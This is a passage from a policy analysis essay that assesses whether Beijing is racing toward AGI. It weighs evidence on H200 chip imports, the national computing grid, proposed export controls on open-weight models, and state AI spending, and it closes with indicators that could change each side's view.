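Beijing has since loosened its limits a little. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The United States allows each company up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026),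 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By November, about 600,000 H200s, enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips, were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies clearly want them, since the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

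This is the best of Chan's three indicators because it can distinguish a government that isn't racing from one that is racing but short of chips. A government desperate for computing power would have emptied the Hong Kong warehouses. ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that China would build huge clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answered that China did have chips, including over a million new ones in 2024 alone by one estimate, but had spread them over small, underused sites. Since then, Beijing's own choices have caused part of the shortage.

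But the refusal is mainly evidence against a sprint. Leaders who expect AGI in the late 2030s could sensibly accept weaker models now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. A task list from late 2025, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, calls for Chinese training chips that reach at least 90% of the performance of advanced foreign ones on a standard measure by 2027. A government pursuing AGI over the longer term would want such chips, but so would one worried only about sanctions.

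Import figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. These chips help the companies a good deal, but they would be a poor base for a secret state project because foreigners often own the buildings.

### A national grid for computing

In February, Chan saw no rush to centralise computing. China was building a nationwide computing network, but the head of the National Data Administration described it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres. Nobody was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres.

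The network has since gained backing at a much higher level. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for it, according to the newsletter Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. A month earlier, the industry ministry had announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A week after the guidelines, Xi visited a data centre hub in Inner Mongolia, praised its growth and warned against disorderly expansion.

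On the day of Xi's visit, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie. He calls computing power a matter of national security and argues that a shortage would hold back industry and defence. He also reports tests in which researchers trained a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98% of single-site efficiency.

The computing network and its monitoring system could serve an AGI race, but they could also be a response to wasted capacity. A country that is racing but short of chips would want to combine its scattered chips for one very large training run, which is close to what Liu describes, and it would need to know where the chips are before it could allocate them. A government frustrated by half-empty data centres would build the same network and monitoring system. The timetable favours the second explanation. *National computing grid to become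 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials and engineers at the World AI Conference in July presented the network as a project lasting decades that would make computing as easy to use as electric light.

Chan's warning sign, a state takeover of private data centres, may also be too narrow. State-owned China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data centre parks, so Beijing could house a large project there without taking over Alibaba's data centres. Who gets to use the biggest clusters, and for what, would be better evidence. Beijing would look more like it was racing if a single laboratory had first claim on them than if thousands of customers were paying to use them.

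### Open models, with conditions

Chan expected that a government racing to build AGI would favour closed models to protect its lead. In February he saw Beijing promoting open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The megaproject's guide still says applicants' results should strengthen open source.

In his July speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi encouraged open source, and some observers took this to mean that Beijing's policy was settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi's next point was about risk and control, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

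On 16 October the government published draft export rules covering 23 AI-related technologies. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, which carries a Reuters report, a model could fall under them in any of three ways:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for the learned numbers);
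- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft doesn't name.

Under China's proposed AI export controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services, but companies would need approval for some transfers of the underlying technology. A person familiar with the discussions expected Beijing to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the commerce ministry calls them targeted and limited in scope. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is keeping access open for now while showing that it can cut it off.

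Alibaba has already released its newest flagship model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 in August after a security review.

By Chan's standard, then, readers should take notice. But openness was probably never a good test. A country that is behind in computing has reasons to publish its models even if it is racing, since open models win users abroad and attract outside developers. The articles on the draft also mention reasons to restrict models that have nothing to do with racing, including that hackers use them, the technology is worth money, and Washington restricts its own exports. The draft could even slow Chinese laboratories down. Their researchers are asking whether they may still train their best models on foreign-owned servers abroad, where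 the powerful chips are, and a government that was racing would probably not want to create that uncertainty.

### How much money and computing

In 2025 ChinaTalk's Skeptic relied on two small numbers. The industry ministry planned data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, and China had spent roughly $300 million on the AI megaproject, most of it on dozens of small research projects.

The Chinese text behind the 1,024 figure reads 不低于1024卡, "no fewer than 1,024 cards". This is a minimum for companies entering a contest, so it doesn't show how large a cluster the ministry ultimately wanted. Still, the Skeptic was roughly right about what the drafters had in mind. They also asked for total computing power above 500 petaflops and chips of at least 500 teraflops each. At that minimum speed, 1,024 chips provide 512 petaflops, just over the required total. The application form also asked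 companies how much they had earned from general AI in the previous financial year, so the ministry evidently meant products that were already on sale.

A later ministry task list, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, sets a 2026 target for systems that can train a model on 10,000 cards for 30 days without trouble. In September 2026 the ministry planned for clusters of up to 100,000 cards, according to *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. That is about a hundred times the 2023 minimum. A contest rule and an industry plan aren't quite comparable, but 1,024 is out of date as a measure of Beijing's ambition.

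The same ministry plan sets a national target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 (TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026)). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. Headlines called the target a fourfold increase, but it doesn't require China to speed up. China had already reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Reaching 9,800 by the end of 2030 would take growth of less than 40% a year. The planners may simply have chosen a target they were sure to beat.

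Most of this capacity is for running models rather than training them. Liu Wenqiang, a vice president of the state institute CCID, expects running them to take 85% of China's AI computing by 2030. That split fits the AI+ policy of spreading existing products, but it leaves room for a large training effort, because the remaining 15% of nearly 10,000 exaflops would be more than half of China's total capacity in September 2026.

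Some of the existing capacity is idle. The industry ministry put average use of computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, reports 52 Chinese sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, but also says some data centres in the western provinces struggle to find customers.

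The megaproject figure is harder to check. The Spanish innovation agency CDTI (2023) reproduces a study that puts the first call, in October 2018, at 870 million yuan, or about $125 million at the time. ChinaTalk's $300 million would therefore have to include later calls, but there is no breakdown in the debate. The programme still funds modestly sized research teams. In the 2026 call, each project may have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Staff at NYU Shanghai, which is jointly run with an American university, are invited to apply, which would be unlikely if the programme were meant to build a secret weapon. Any classified projects presumably have different rules.

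Much larger sums appear in other sources. *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) describes a state fund of 60 billion yuan, about 27 times ChinaTalk's figure for the megaproject. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for areas including chips, robots and new materials. The ministry's plan projects a further 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) for information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, which includes ordinary networks as well as data centres. For comparison, Brookings put the AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026 alone at $650 billion.

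None of these sums is reserved for AGI. They show that Beijing takes AI very seriously, and they no longer support the Skeptic's impression that the government spends little. But a government would also spend this way if it wanted productive factories, a chip industry that can survive sanctions and a modern army. Spending is poor evidence of a race to AGI unless the money goes to a project that makes sense only if AGI is the goal.

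### What would change each side's mind

Chan and ChinaTalk have both named signs to watch for. By late 2026, export policy has begun to shift and the computing network has the leadership's signature, so sceptics need to be more specific about what would persuade them. Reasonable candidates are:

- Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong in bulk, and most go to one or two laboratories for training.
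- The state gives a named laboratory or agency first claim on a 100,000-chip cluster.
- One of the detailed plans that follow the Five-Year Plan sets a budget or a date for 通用人工智能 and describes it as human-level AI.
- Leading Chinese laboratories stop publishing their research as well as their weights, and officials turn out to have ordered it.

Bulk imports alone shouldn't be enough, since Beijing might give in to companies that need chips for ordinary products.

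People who believe Beijing is secretly racing to build AGI would have reason to doubt it if the chips are still in Hong Kong a year from now, the largest clusters mostly serve ordinary customers, and the final export rules do not restrict most open models. They could fairly reply that these facts would rule out only a large, hurried effort. But anyone who treats every such fact as part of the deception holds a view that no evidence could change, and has no more reason to suspect Beijing than any other government.

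None of these tests would detect a small military programme. People with access to classified intelligence may know whether one exists, but neither the believers nor the sceptics in the public debate have produced evidence about it.
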